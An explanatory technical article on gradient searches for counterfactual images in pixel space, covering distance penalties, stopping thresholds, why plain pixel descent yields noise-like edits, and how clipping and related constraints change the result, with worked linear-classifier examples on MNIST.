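# Gradient search for counterfactual images in pixel space: noise, clipping and distance penalties

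## Searching for a counterfactual image by changing pixels

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "healthy". A counterfactual image is a copy of a picture, altered so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. Researchers make these images to explain individual decisions. If a small change to a scan turns the output from "tumour" to "healthy", the change is a clue to what the original output depended on.

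*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) is the best-known statement of the idea. Its example is a loan applicant whom a lender rejected on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. The lender can explain the decision by giving the second figure, without describing the inside of its model. With an image, the inputs are pixel brightness values, and there are hundreds or millions of them.

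MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A picture of a 4, read row by row, becomes a vector x of 784 numbers, which is the classifier's input. Every possible greyscale picture of this size is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and changing a picture means moving to another point.

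Now suppose the classifier distinguishes only 4s from 9s, like the one Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) trained to compare search methods in *Latent-CF*. Let f(x) be the probability it gives to "9", with the remainder going to "4", and suppose f(x) is 0.01 for our 4. The target class is 9, so the task is to find a picture x' close to x for which f(x') is high. A person with a pencil would probably close the open top of the 4, but gradient descent works only with the 784 pixel values and the classifier's output.

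### The objective and the steps

The search needs a single number that falls as the picture improves. The usual choice adds two terms:

L(x') = prediction loss(f(x'), p) + λ · d(x, x')

Here p is the target-class probability that the search aims for. The prediction loss grows with the gap between f(x') and p. The second term is the distance penalty, in which d measures how far x' is from x, for instance by summing the absolute changes of all the pixels (the L1 distance), and λ, the penalty weight, sets how heavily the distance is weighted. A larger λ keeps x' closer to the original. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in this general form, which can also include penalties other than distance. Seldon's *CF*, the documentation of a counterfactual search in the software library Alibi Explain, gives a concrete version that adds λ times the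 L1 distance to the squared gap between f(x') and p.

In the basic version the search begins with x' as an exact copy of x. The classifier processes the copy and returns 0.01. Next comes the gradient, a list of 784 slopes, one for each pixel, each giving the rate at which L would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter while the others stayed as they were. Backpropagation, the procedure that neural networks already use for training, yields all 784 in one backward pass. Then every pixel moves a little against its own slope:

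x' ← x' − α · ∇L(x')

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. After each step, the classifier processes the new image, which gives a new gradient for the next step.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of these changes. It uses the squared loss without the distance penalty, the target is p = 0.5, and f(x') has risen to 0.2. The gradient of the loss is then 2 · (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6 times the gradient of f. With α = 0.1, a pixel whose brightening raises f at a rate of 0.3 gets brighter by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018. A pixel with a rate of −0.05 gets darker by 0.003, and only a pixel with a rate of exactly zero doesn't change.

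The choice of prediction loss mostly affects speed, though the effect can be large. A two-class network typically computes an unbounded score s, then converts it to a probability by f = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This curve is nearly flat at both ends. For a picture at f = 0.01 with a target of 1, the squared loss has a slope of about −0.02 with respect to s, whereas cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of f, has a slope of −0.99. With the same step size, the first step therefore moves the picture about fifty times as far under cross-entropy. Altmeyer and colleagues use cross-entropy.

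The search doesn't strictly require access to the network's internals. When a user can only submit images and read the predicted probabilities, Seldon estimates the gradients numerically by changing inputs slightly and recording how the prediction changes. For a 784-pixel digit image, this takes at least 784 extra predictions per step, so people prefer backpropagation when it is available.

### The same machinery as training, pointed at the picture

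Like neural network training, the search for a counterfactual image reduces a loss step by step, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights, the internal numbers that determine the network's output. Wachter and colleagues compare the two problems. Training keeps the data fixed and finds the weights w that minimise the total loss over all labelled examples, plus a term that restrains the weights. The search keeps the trained w fixed, replaces the true label with the desired one, and finds the image x' that minimises the loss plus a term for its distance from x.

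The small digit classifier in Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances on MNIST*, a worked example for the same library, has 412,778 weights, which training adjusts using 60,000 pictures. The search adjusts only the 784 pixel values of one picture. It doesn't change the classifier, so the errors and the accuracy (98.7% on test digits in this example) stay the same. The altered picture is therefore evidence about the classifier that made the original decision, not about a retrained one.

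### When to stop

Altmeyer and colleagues describe two common rules for stopping the search. One stops it after a fixed number of steps, which can be too early, when the picture is still classified as a 4, or long after the output has changed. The other stops it as soon as the probability of the target class reaches a threshold. They prefer the second rule because it depends on the classifier's output.

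A common threshold for stopping the search is a target probability of 0.5. A classifier with two classes is undecided at this value, and the pictures with that output form its decision boundary. A search that stops there only has to make "9" as probable as "4". The result shows what would have just tipped the decision, and it may well still look like a 4 to a person. With ten classes, a probability above 0.5 still guarantees that the target class wins, but a class can win with much less if the other nine split the rest.

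The other common stopping point is near 0.99. Seldon sets a target of 1.0 with a tolerance of 0.01, so the classifier must give the new class a probability of at least 0.99. Starting from a 7 and allowing any other class, the search found a 9 with a probability of 0.992 in about eight seconds. When the target class was set to 1, it reached 0.9999, and the difference between the two pictures shows that it had removed the top part of the 7.

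A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of s = 0, and a probability of 0.99 to s = 4.6. Our 4 starts at a probability of 0.01, or s = −4.6, so reaching the stricter threshold requires twice the change in score. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that when the search changes the pixels themselves, the changes grew larger and the images moved further from real digits as the required confidence rose.

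Some implementations stop when the output is within a tolerance of p, whether above or below it. If p is set to the lower threshold of 0.5, a search that starts below it can stop at 0.49, where the image is still classified as a 4. Stopping only once the output exceeds p, or setting p slightly above 0.5, avoids this.

### Where the method comes from

Wachter and colleagues published their article in a law journal and revised it in 2018. Their subject was the European Union's data protection regulation and what people can learn about automated decisions that affect them. The algorithm takes up only a few pages. It minimises

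λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

where y' is the desired output. Their λ multiplies the prediction loss. In the objective given earlier, and everywhere below, λ multiplies the distance, so a large λ in their formula corresponds to a small one here. Dividing their expression by λ turns one convention into the other. Both remain in use: Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, still attach the weight to the prediction loss.

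Neither convention settles what the weight should be, and a single fixed value is risky. With an active distance penalty, the minimum of the sum generally falls a little short of the target probability, because the pull towards the target and the pull back towards x cancel out there. If the penalty is too heavy, the picture never changes class. Wachter and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly, raising their weight each time until the solution was close enough to the target. Seldon automates the same idea in the other convention. It first tries values of λ from 0.1 down to 0.0000000001 to find a range in which counterfactuals exist, then repeatedly halves that range to find the largest λ that still meets the target. The first few rounds typically produce pictures unlike real digits, and later rounds produce sparser ones.

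Wachter and colleagues ran the search with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. They thought the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant, and reported that any optimiser able to train the classifier seemed to work equally well. They worried more about local minima, points where every small move makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. So they ran the search several times from different random values of x' and kept the best solution. The other solutions were also useful as alternative explanations of the same decision.

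Wachter and colleagues ran their experiments on tabular data, not images. One network predicted law students' first-year grades from three variables, and another predicted a diabetes risk score between 0 and 1 from eight. For the second network, they asked what would have to differ for a person to have a score of 0.5. They found, for example, that the first person would have scored 0.51 with a serum insulin level of 154.3. A statement like this about one variable is much easier to check against common sense than a list of 784 brightness changes, and Wachter and colleagues wrote that explanations of this kind would need further research before anyone could rely on them for natural images.

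### Four properties of a counterfactual image

Later work uses a few standard terms for what a counterfactual should achieve. Validity means that the classifier outputs the target class for x'. Proximity means that x' is close to x under a stated distance.

Sparsity means that few pixels differ between the original image and the counterfactual. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) defines it as the number of features that changed, while *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactual methods, uses the fraction. In both cases, a lower number means a sparser change. The count ignores the size of each change, so a pixel that moves by 0.001 adds as much as one that goes from black to white.

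x' is plausible if it looks like a real member of the target class or, in statistical terms, if it is likely given the data. *CEL* measures this with a separate model that estimates how probable an input is. Oueslati and colleagues first describe plausibility as a matter of human judgement, then define it technically as lying within the data manifold, the small region of the 784-dimensional space near which real images lie.

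Some of these properties support one another, and others conflict. According to the 2023 documentation paper for the R package *counterfactuals*, a sparse counterfactual also tends to be close to the original, but a close one tends to keep the original's prediction, which works against validity. A close image is not necessarily sparse. If all 784 pixels change by 0.01, the new image is very close to the original but not sparse at all. A counterfactual can also be valid and close without being plausible. This can happen with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels them.

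### Plain pixel descent

The simplest search sets λ to zero, which removes the distance term. It lets the pixels take any value and uses gradient descent on them to reduce the prediction loss until the output reaches p. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this method Feature GD and describe it as minimising an L2 distance to the decision boundary. Given their account of the loss, this distance seems to be the gap between the classifier's output and 0.5, not a distance between two images.

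The objective includes only one of the four properties, validity. The condition f(x') = 0.5 is one equation in 784 unknowns, so its solutions typically form a 783-dimensional surface of images. These include good 9s, grey static, and 4s with a faint pattern laid over them. The prediction loss is zero for all of them, so it provides no basis for choosing among them.

The starting point and the route determine which picture the search produces. The search begins at x, and its total displacement cannot exceed the combined length of its steps, so if the output reaches the threshold after a few short steps, x' is still near x. Nothing else keeps the two close. If the search began from random pixels, as Wachter and colleagues' did, it would need a distance term to connect the result to the original 4. If it began at x but the threshold were raised to 0.99, the picture would keep changing, with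 no distance term to hold it near x. The route depends on the slopes at each step, and so on how the classifier's output responds to each of the 784 pixels, including those in the empty margin around the digit.

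## Why plain gradient descent produces noise

Plain gradient descent on pixels usually produces a picture that looks like the original with faint static over it. Noise here means many small changes to individual pixels that form no visible shape.

Noise looks different from other image defects. It adds fine detail, whereas blur averages neighbouring pixels, which softens edges and removes fine detail. Compression artefacts, such as the square blocks in a heavily compressed JPEG, follow a grid set by the file format and unrelated to any classifier. A stroke in the wrong place is a large change to a few adjoining pixels. The result may be a poor 9, but a person can point to the stroke and describe it, which is hardly possible with hundreds of scattered changes of 4% each.

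The word "noise" is slightly misleading, since every change follows from the classifier's slopes and none is random.

### A linear classifier with 784 pixels

A linear classifier shows the effect without the complications of a deep network. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, s = w · x + b, and the probability of the target class is again 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In this invented example, the original image has 634 black pixels (value 0) and 150 white ones (value 1). Half the white pixels have a weight of +0.05 and half −0.05, so they cancel out, and the black ones contribute nothing. The score therefore equals b, which is −2, and the probability is 0.12. The search must raise the score to 0, where the probability is 0.5.

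The slope of the score with respect to a pixel is that pixel's weight, which stays the same throughout the search. The prediction loss multiplies all 784 slopes by one common factor, which affects the length of a step but not its direction. Every step therefore moves the picture along w, and the total change is a · w for some number a. This raises the score by a · ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, 50 · 0.10² + 734 · 0.05² = 2.335. The score must rise by 2, so a = 2/2.335 = 0.857.

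| Pixels | Number | Weight | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | +0.10 | +0.086 | 0.086 |
| Black | 292 | +0.05 | +0.043 | 0.043 |
| Black | 292 | −0.05 | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| White | 75 | +0.05 | +0.043 | 1.043 |
| White | 75 | −0.05 | −0.043 | 0.957 |

All 784 pixels change, and the L2 distance between the two images is 1.31. The search also pushes 367 pixels out of the allowed range, 292 of them below black and 75 above white, which clipping would prevent.

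The 50 pixels with the largest weights supply only 0.43 of the 2 points, and the other 734 supply 1.57, at about 0.002 each. If the 50 strong pixels lay across the open top of the 4, where a person would draw the missing stroke, the stroke would be hard to see, because its brightness would be 0.086 and 292 other background pixels would be half as bright.

If each pixel changed by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.08 instead of 2.

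### Why no smaller L2 change exists

The noisy solution is also the closest one under L2 distance. Any change r to the picture can be written as r = a · w + v, where v is at right angles to w. The part v doesn't affect the score, because w · v = 0, but it adds to the length of the change, since ‖r‖² = a² · ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². The shortest change that raises the score by 2 therefore has v = 0, and this is the change that plain pixel descent produces. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show that the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary of a linear classifier is −(s/‖w‖²) · w. In practice, they lengthen it by 2% to cross the boundary.

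Spreading a change over many pixels keeps the L2 distance small because the distance squares each pixel's change. Moving one pixel by 0.4 adds as much squared distance as moving about 87 pixels by 0.043. If the single pixel has a weight of 0.10, it raises the score by 0.04, whereas the 87 pixels, with weights of 0.05, raise it by 0.19. Changing only the 50 strong pixels would require moving each by 0.4, which gives an L2 distance of 2.83, more than twice the minimum.

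Adam, the optimiser that Wachter and colleagues used, spreads the change even more uniformly. It divides each pixel's step by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients, so in this example the size of the weight cancels out and only its sign remains. All 784 pixels, from those with tiny weights to the 50 strong ones, would move by 0.048, and the L2 distance would be 1.34.

### Many tiny effects add up

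Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a linear classifier has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε · m · n. With more inputs, the score changes more even though each input still moves by only ε. In the example, m is 0.053 and n is 784, so changing each pixel by 0.048 moves the score by about 2 points. With four times as many pixels and the same average weight, a change of 0.012 per pixel would have the same effect.

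They also tested a real linear classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%. The pattern they added came from the signs of the weights, and they found that a person could not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. So even an accurate linear classifier can produce this kind of noise.

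A change of 0.25 per pixel is easy to see on a digit, although people can still read the digit. On photographs, which have far more pixels, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a deep network, with steps of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 length of the change needed by that of the picture. This ratio averaged 0.11 and 0.20 for two networks trained on MNIST, between 0.02 and 0.03 for small colour photographs, and between 0.002 and 0.003 for large ones. The ratio in the linear example is 0.107, so its numbers are realistic for digits. The smaller ratios for larger images fit the argument about dimension, but the networks, training data and number of classes also differed, so these measurements can't isolate the effect of the pixel count.

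For linear classifiers, the argument follows from arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks by supposing that these behave almost linearly around a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this directly. A network built from piecewise linear parts divides the space of pictures into regions, and it is exactly linear within each one. If the assumption held, a picture and its adversarial version should share a region, but the line between them crossed many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction. Tiny effects can still add up in such a network, but the slopes change along the way. A search that recomputes the gradient after each step can follow those changes, which may partly explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' repeated steps needed an average change about a fifth as large as the one-step method did.

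A change that touches every pixel may look like static to a person, yet most of its effect on the output may come from a few fixed patterns. In the linear example there is only one, the weight vector. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar result for a network with 784 inputs. It identifies seven directions to which the network responds most strongly. Removing the part of an adversarial change that lies along these seven reduced its effect by roughly two thirds, while removing seven random directions barely reduced it.

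### Nothing ties neighbouring pixels together

The prediction loss depends on the picture only through the classifier's output. It has no term that compares neighboring pixels, so it doesn't explicitly favor pen strokes, which are runs of adjoining pixels that change together. In the linear example, we could shuffle the 784 pixel positions at random, moving each weight with its pixel, and the search would still change each pixel by the same amount.

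The gradients of deep networks are also grainy in practice. This is true even of convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, which apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels and so might be expected to give those pixels similar slopes. Most of the research on this concerns saliency maps, which display the gradient for a single picture as an explanation. The results may not fully apply to a search, because a search adds up many gradients, and parts that switch sign from one step to the next cancel out.

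*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the grain to max-pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the position of that value receives the window's whole gradient and the other positions receive zero, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling shares the gradient equally among the positions. In ResNet50, a widely used network for photographs, the high-frequency content of the gradient (variation from one pixel to the next) jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so training can't be the source. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the two versions clearly diverged. Since they changed only this component, the result is good evidence that max-pooling is a cause. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*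 (2026) cites this explanation as the likely reason gradient methods perform poorly on convolutional networks.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, look instead at ReLU, the function that most image networks apply between layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoother and sharper versions of ReLU on four image datasets, with ten random initialisations for each. The sharper the function, the grainier the gradients were on average. In one comparison on photographs, their measure of average spatial frequency was 0.390 with standard ReLU and 0.202 with a smooth version.

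They attribute grain in the gradient to a real dependence of the network on fine detail. They support this with a theorem that links abrupt changes in the network's output to high frequencies in its gradient, for data such as images in which neighbouring values are strongly correlated. The proof approximates the network as a simpler mathematical object, and they advise caution where those approximations are known to mislead, for instance about the effect of depth. The smoothing experiment, which doesn't depend on the proof, shows that the choice of activation function affects the grain.

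*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that differentiation itself also makes fine variation more prominent. Suppose that as one pixel gets brighter, the output follows a broad wave of height 1 plus a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats a hundred times as often. The ripple hardly affects the output, but its steepest slope is the same as the broad wave's. Gradient descent uses only slopes, so it can give both the same weight at a given point.

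The grain also arises because each pixel's slope combines a very large number of contributions. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, writes the slope as a sum over every path through the network from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes a product of weights and of factors from layers such as ReLU and max-pooling. These factors depend on the input, so a small change to the picture can switch paths on or off. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the gradient can therefore change erratically between pictures that a person can't tell apart.

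Researchers still disagree about whether the grain contains useful information. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as before, which suggests that much of the grain is an artefact. Mehrpanah and colleagues object that such filters can produce a smooth explanation of something other than the actual network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* leaves the question open. The second view seems safer for a counterfactual search, because each step moves the picture along the gradient, including its grain. The network can respond strongly to a change that follows a fine pattern exactly, even if that pattern matters little for ordinary changes.

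### Training data leave most directions unconstrained

The corner pixels of MNIST pictures are black in every training example. When a linear classifier learns by gradient descent, each training picture adjusts a pixel's weight in proportion to that pixel's brightness. A pixel that is always black therefore keeps its random starting weight, unless some other term in the training shrinks it. This doesn't hurt accuracy, because the weight always multiplies zero. But a counterfactual search changes the corner pixels according to their weights, even though those weights contain no information about 4s and 9s.

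Convolutional networks avoid this exact case because they reuse the same weights across the picture, but they have a more general version of the problem. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2023) argues that training determines a classifier's behaviour only on the data manifold. The slopes in directions that lead away from the manifold are "ill-specified", because many classifiers with equal accuracy on real pictures would have different slopes there. Since real images occupy few of the available dimensions, most directions lead away from the manifold, and a search that follows the gradient will probably leave it.

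They tested this on points from a manifold they knew exactly, a helix, which is a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. One class lay on the upper half and the other on the lower half. They ran 1,000 searches that all reached the required confidence. Searches that changed the three coordinates directly ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, compared with 0.01 for searches within a model that had learned the helix's shape. This demonstrates the effect in three dimensions, but the evidence for images is less direct because nobody has a formula for their manifold.

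In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated how much of the space of pictures a network assigns to each class. They worked with small colour photographs of 3,072 values each. Starting from random static, they used gradient ascent to raise the probability of one class above 0.9, repeated this many times, and measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure.

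If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture should be close to it, and a small change that resembles nothing in particular should be enough to reach it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a simplified case in which the region is an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the region fell from about 500 when the region had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all of them. They then compared 18 networks and found, as predicted, that networks whose regions had more dimensions were easier to fool, and that pictures lay closer to those regions. This supports their hypothesis, but the networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of dimensions is the cause.

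### Plateaus and steep transitions

Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, tried the pixel search under conditions that should have favoured it. Their MNIST network had been adversarially trained, with correctly labelled adversarial examples in the training set. They minimised cross-entropy plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.001, using Adam, and stopped at a target probability of 0.99 or after 500 steps. They made dozens of attempts, and many were unconvincing. A search from a 5 to a 1 produced a noisy picture that, in their judgement, resembled no digit.

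With larger values of λ, which might have removed the noise, the search never reached the target class, probably because cross-entropy becomes weak relative to the L1 penalty near the end of the search. At a probability of 0.99, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the score is only −0.01, while the L1 penalty pushes every changed pixel back towards its original value with a constant slope of λ. At that probability, a pixel can hold its new value only if it affects the score at a rate of at least 0.1 when λ = 0.001, or at least 1 when λ = 0.01.

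To explain the poor results, Theobald and colleagues examined how a classifier's probability changes between two real digits. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code, here of 16 numbers, and can turn a code back into a picture. They decoded pictures from points along the straight line between the codes of a 5 and a 1, and plotted the probability of "1" at each point for 50 classifiers trained on pictures. The curves stayed close to 0, rose steeply, then stayed close to 1. Fifty classifiers trained on the codes gave much smoother curves.

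They explain that the real pictures of each class form a cluster, with almost no training data between the clusters. The classifier can put its boundary anywhere in this gap, and cross-entropy training rewards a sharp transition. A search that starts from the 5 soon reaches the transition, and the probability of a 1 jumps to 0.99 while the picture is still in the gap. The stopping rule then ends the search before a 1 has formed.

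The curves show plateaus and steep transitions, but along a route that the pixel search doesn't take. Theobald and colleagues also plotted the probability along a straight line between the two pictures themselves, where the transition was wider. Part of the steepness in the first plot therefore comes from the autoencoder, which squeezes the unrealistic pictures between classes into a thin layer of codes. The flat stretch near 0 also can't slow this search much, because cross-entropy keeps a strong slope at low probabilities.

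In a shorter 2024 paper, also called *Clarity*, Theobald and colleagues describe the plateau effect as a conjecture. They add that it makes the gradient noisy and less informative, and that the search stops too early on the upper plateau. They compared methods on six pairs of digits, choosing the best λ for each by eye, and concluded that the pixel search of Wachter and colleagues fails to converge on images. This is too strong as a general claim, since Seldon's search on MNIST did reach its target classes. No experiment in either paper varies the steepness of the transition while keeping everything else the same, so the link between plateaus and noise remains untested.

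Some evidence also suggests that early stopping isn't the main cause. If it were, a stricter threshold should give the new digit time to form, but in Balasubramanian and colleagues' pixel searches, a stricter threshold moved the images further from real digits. Similarly, in the linear example, raising the target probability from 0.5 to 0.99 makes every change 3.3 times as large without altering the pattern.

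## Clipping pixel values

In the linear example, plain pixel descent pushed 367 of the 784 pixels below black or above white. No screen can show such values. It displays −0.043 as ordinary black, so the picture that a person sees differs from the one that the classifier evaluated. Clipping keeps the two the same by resetting every pixel to the allowed range after each step:

x' ← min(1, max(0, x'))

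A value of 1.043 becomes 1, a value of −0.043 becomes 0, and a value of 0.3 stays as it is.

### Projection onto a box

Images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1 form a box in pixel space, which is a square for two pixels and a 784-dimensional cube for 784. Projecting a point onto the box means replacing it with the nearest point in the box. Squared L2 distance is a sum with one term per pixel, so the nearest point can be found one pixel at a time. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) solves this problem for a general lower limit l and upper limit u. A pixel with value y becomes max(l, min(y, u)), which is clipping. *Optimization for Amortized Inverse Problems* (2022) gives the same projection for the range from 0 to 1. A search that alternates gradient steps with projections is called projected gradient descent.

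The clipping limits have to match the scale of the classifier's input. If preprocessing rescales brightness to between −0.5 and 0.5, black is −0.5, and a lower limit of 0 would turn the black background mid-grey.

### The linear example with clipping

In the example, 292 black pixels have negative weights, so every step pushes their values below 0 and clipping returns them to 0. Clipping likewise keeps the 75 white pixels with positive weights at 1. These 367 pixels can't raise the score, so the other 417 must raise it by the full 2 points. The squared weights of those 417 pixels sum to 1.4175, so the multiplier a rises from 0.857 to 2/1.4175 = 1.411.

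| Pixels | Number | Weight | Change without clipping | Change with clipping | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | +0.10 | +0.086 | +0.141 | 0.141 |
| Black | 292 | +0.05 | +0.043 | +0.071 | 0.071 |
| Black | 292 | −0.05 | −0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 75 | +0.05 | +0.043 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 75 | −0.05 | −0.043 | −0.071 | 0.929 |

Clipping makes the edit sparser, reducing the share of pixels that change from 100% to 53%. The L2 distance from the original image rises from 1.31 to 1.68, but the L1 distance falls slightly, from 35.7 to 32.9.

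No picture within the range reaches the boundary at a smaller L2 distance. A blocked pixel can move in only one direction, and that direction lowers the score, so the best change does not alter it. The argument about right angles from the unclipped case still holds for the remaining 417 pixels, so the result is still noise.

Clipping also doesn't select pixels by importance. In the example, the 50 strong pixels now supply 0.71 of the 2 points, up from 0.43, but only because they have positive weights on a black background. If their weights were negative, clipping would block all 50, and the edit would consist entirely of weak pixels.

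### Why black backgrounds matter

With clipping, a black pixel can only get brighter. If the slopes in a black background are positive about as often as negative, clipping removes roughly half of the background edits and leaves the rest as bright specks. These specks are also brighter than they would be without clipping (0.071 instead of 0.043 for most of them in the example), because the change in the model's output has to come from fewer pixels.

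MNIST pictures are mostly background. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists 19.1% of the pixel values in the training set as non-zero, which leaves 80.9% black. Graham (2013), in *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition*, gives an average of 150 non-zero pixels per digit, which is the same share. The linear example also has 150 white pixels. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports 81.3% background in a version with only black and white pixels.

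These figures allow a rough estimate of clipping's effect on MNIST, which is the author's arithmetic and not a published result. Suppose that plain pixel descent would change every pixel, and that each is equally likely to be pushed up or down. Clipping then blocks the change in half of the black pixels, or 40.5% of the picture. If no stroke pixel were fully white, the remaining 59.5% would change. If every stroke pixel were fully white, clipping would block half of those too, and 50% would change. The true figure should lie in between because the strokes contain greys, which the dataset description hosted by Hugging Face attributes to anti-aliasing, the smoothing of edges when the original images were resized. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured 60.0% with clipping, close to the upper end of this range.

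The agreement may be partly luck. Their pictures showed only 4s and 9s, and their classifier was a convolutional network, whose slopes change during the search. If the search pushes a background pixel down at first and up later, the pixel can still end above 0, which would raise the share.

Clipping would have almost no effect on a mid-grey photograph. If all 784 pixels in the example started at 0.5, with the constant b adjusted so that the score was again −2, the largest change would be 0.086, which would leave every pixel far from the limits. The clipped and unclipped searches would produce the same picture and change every pixel. Real photographs have some pixels at the limits, such as those in an overexposed sky or a deep shadow, but usually far fewer than a digit has. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* lists the small colour photographs of the standard CIFAR-10 collection as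 "dense". A change of 0.007, the size that Goodfellow and colleagues used on photographs, can push a pixel out of range only if the pixel is already within 0.007 of black or white.

So the extra sparsity comes mostly from the background and is weak evidence about the classifier. This affects comparisons based on the share of pixels changed, since the same search with the same clip could change 53% of the pixels in a digit and 100% in a photograph.

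### Operations that resemble clipping

Gradient clipping limits the slopes, not the pixel values. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) defines a version that replaces any slope above a threshold τ with τ, and any slope below −τ with −τ. This guards against rare, extremely large gradients during training. In a pixel search, it would shorten some steps, but a black pixel could still drift below 0 over many steps.

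Another operation caps how far each pixel may move from its original value. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a search that projects the picture back within this cap after each step. This method is also called projected gradient descent, but each pixel's allowed range is centred on its original value and is usually much narrower than the full range of valid values. The cap doesn't make the edit sparse. With a cap of 0.05 and no range limits, the linear example can still reach the boundary, but it changes all 784 pixels. With the range limits added, the 417 movable pixels can raise the score by at most 1.17, and the search stalls at a probability of 0.30.

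Clipping once, after the search has finished, is riskier than clipping at every step. In the linear example, the unclipped search stops at a probability of 0.5. Resetting the 367 illegal pixels then lowers the score by 0.79 and the probability to 0.31, so the classifier outputs the original class again and the picture is no longer a counterfactual. *SparseFool* (2018), which looks for adversarial examples that change few pixels, also notes that the picture may no longer lie on the estimated decision boundary once the invalid values are readjusted. Clipping at every step avoids this problem because the classifier always evaluates the clipped picture, so the search can change other pixels to compensate.

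Saving the picture to a file causes a similar but smaller problem, because an ordinary greyscale file stores only 256 brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, round each pixel to the nearest level and find that this slightly weakens the result. Where necessary, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time. The edits in the clipped example are 18 and 36 levels, so rounding hardly affects them, but it can matter for edits of only one or two levels.

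A change of variables removes the need to clip at all. Carlini and Wagner give each pixel a new variable v, which can take any value, and compute the brightness as

x' = ½ (tanh(v) + 1)

The value of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x' stays between 0 and 1 however the search adjusts v. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup and Adaptive Step Size* (2024) adapts the formula to enforce both the allowed range and a cap on the change per pixel.

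Black backgrounds are awkward for this method because pure black corresponds to v = −∞, so a search can't start there. Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly to avoid a division by zero. The curve is also very flat near black. The slope of x' with respect to v is 2x'(1 − x'), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.002 for a pixel at 0.001. Ordinary gradient descent would therefore change the background very slowly at first, even where the classifier's slopes are steep.

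### Clipping and momentum

Many searches use Adam, which moves each pixel according to a running average of its recent gradients, called momentum. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work poorly with such optimisers, because they don't account for the change it makes to a pixel's value.

Suppose a black pixel has been pushed downwards for many steps. The clip has held it at 0, but the running average still points strongly downwards. If the slope now reverses with equal strength, the pixel starts to brighten only on the seventh step, because Adam's usual setting keeps 90% of the old average at each step. In the linear example the slopes never reverse, so momentum causes no such delay. With Adam, the clip blocks the same 367 pixels, and each of the other 417 moves by 0.086.

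One way to avoid this problem is to put the clip inside the objective, so that stored pixel values can go out of range but the classifier receives the clipped ones. Carlini and Wagner point out that the search can then get stuck. Once a stored value is well outside the range, a small change to it doesn't change the clipped image, so the classifier's gradient for that pixel is zero, even if bringing the pixel back into range would help.

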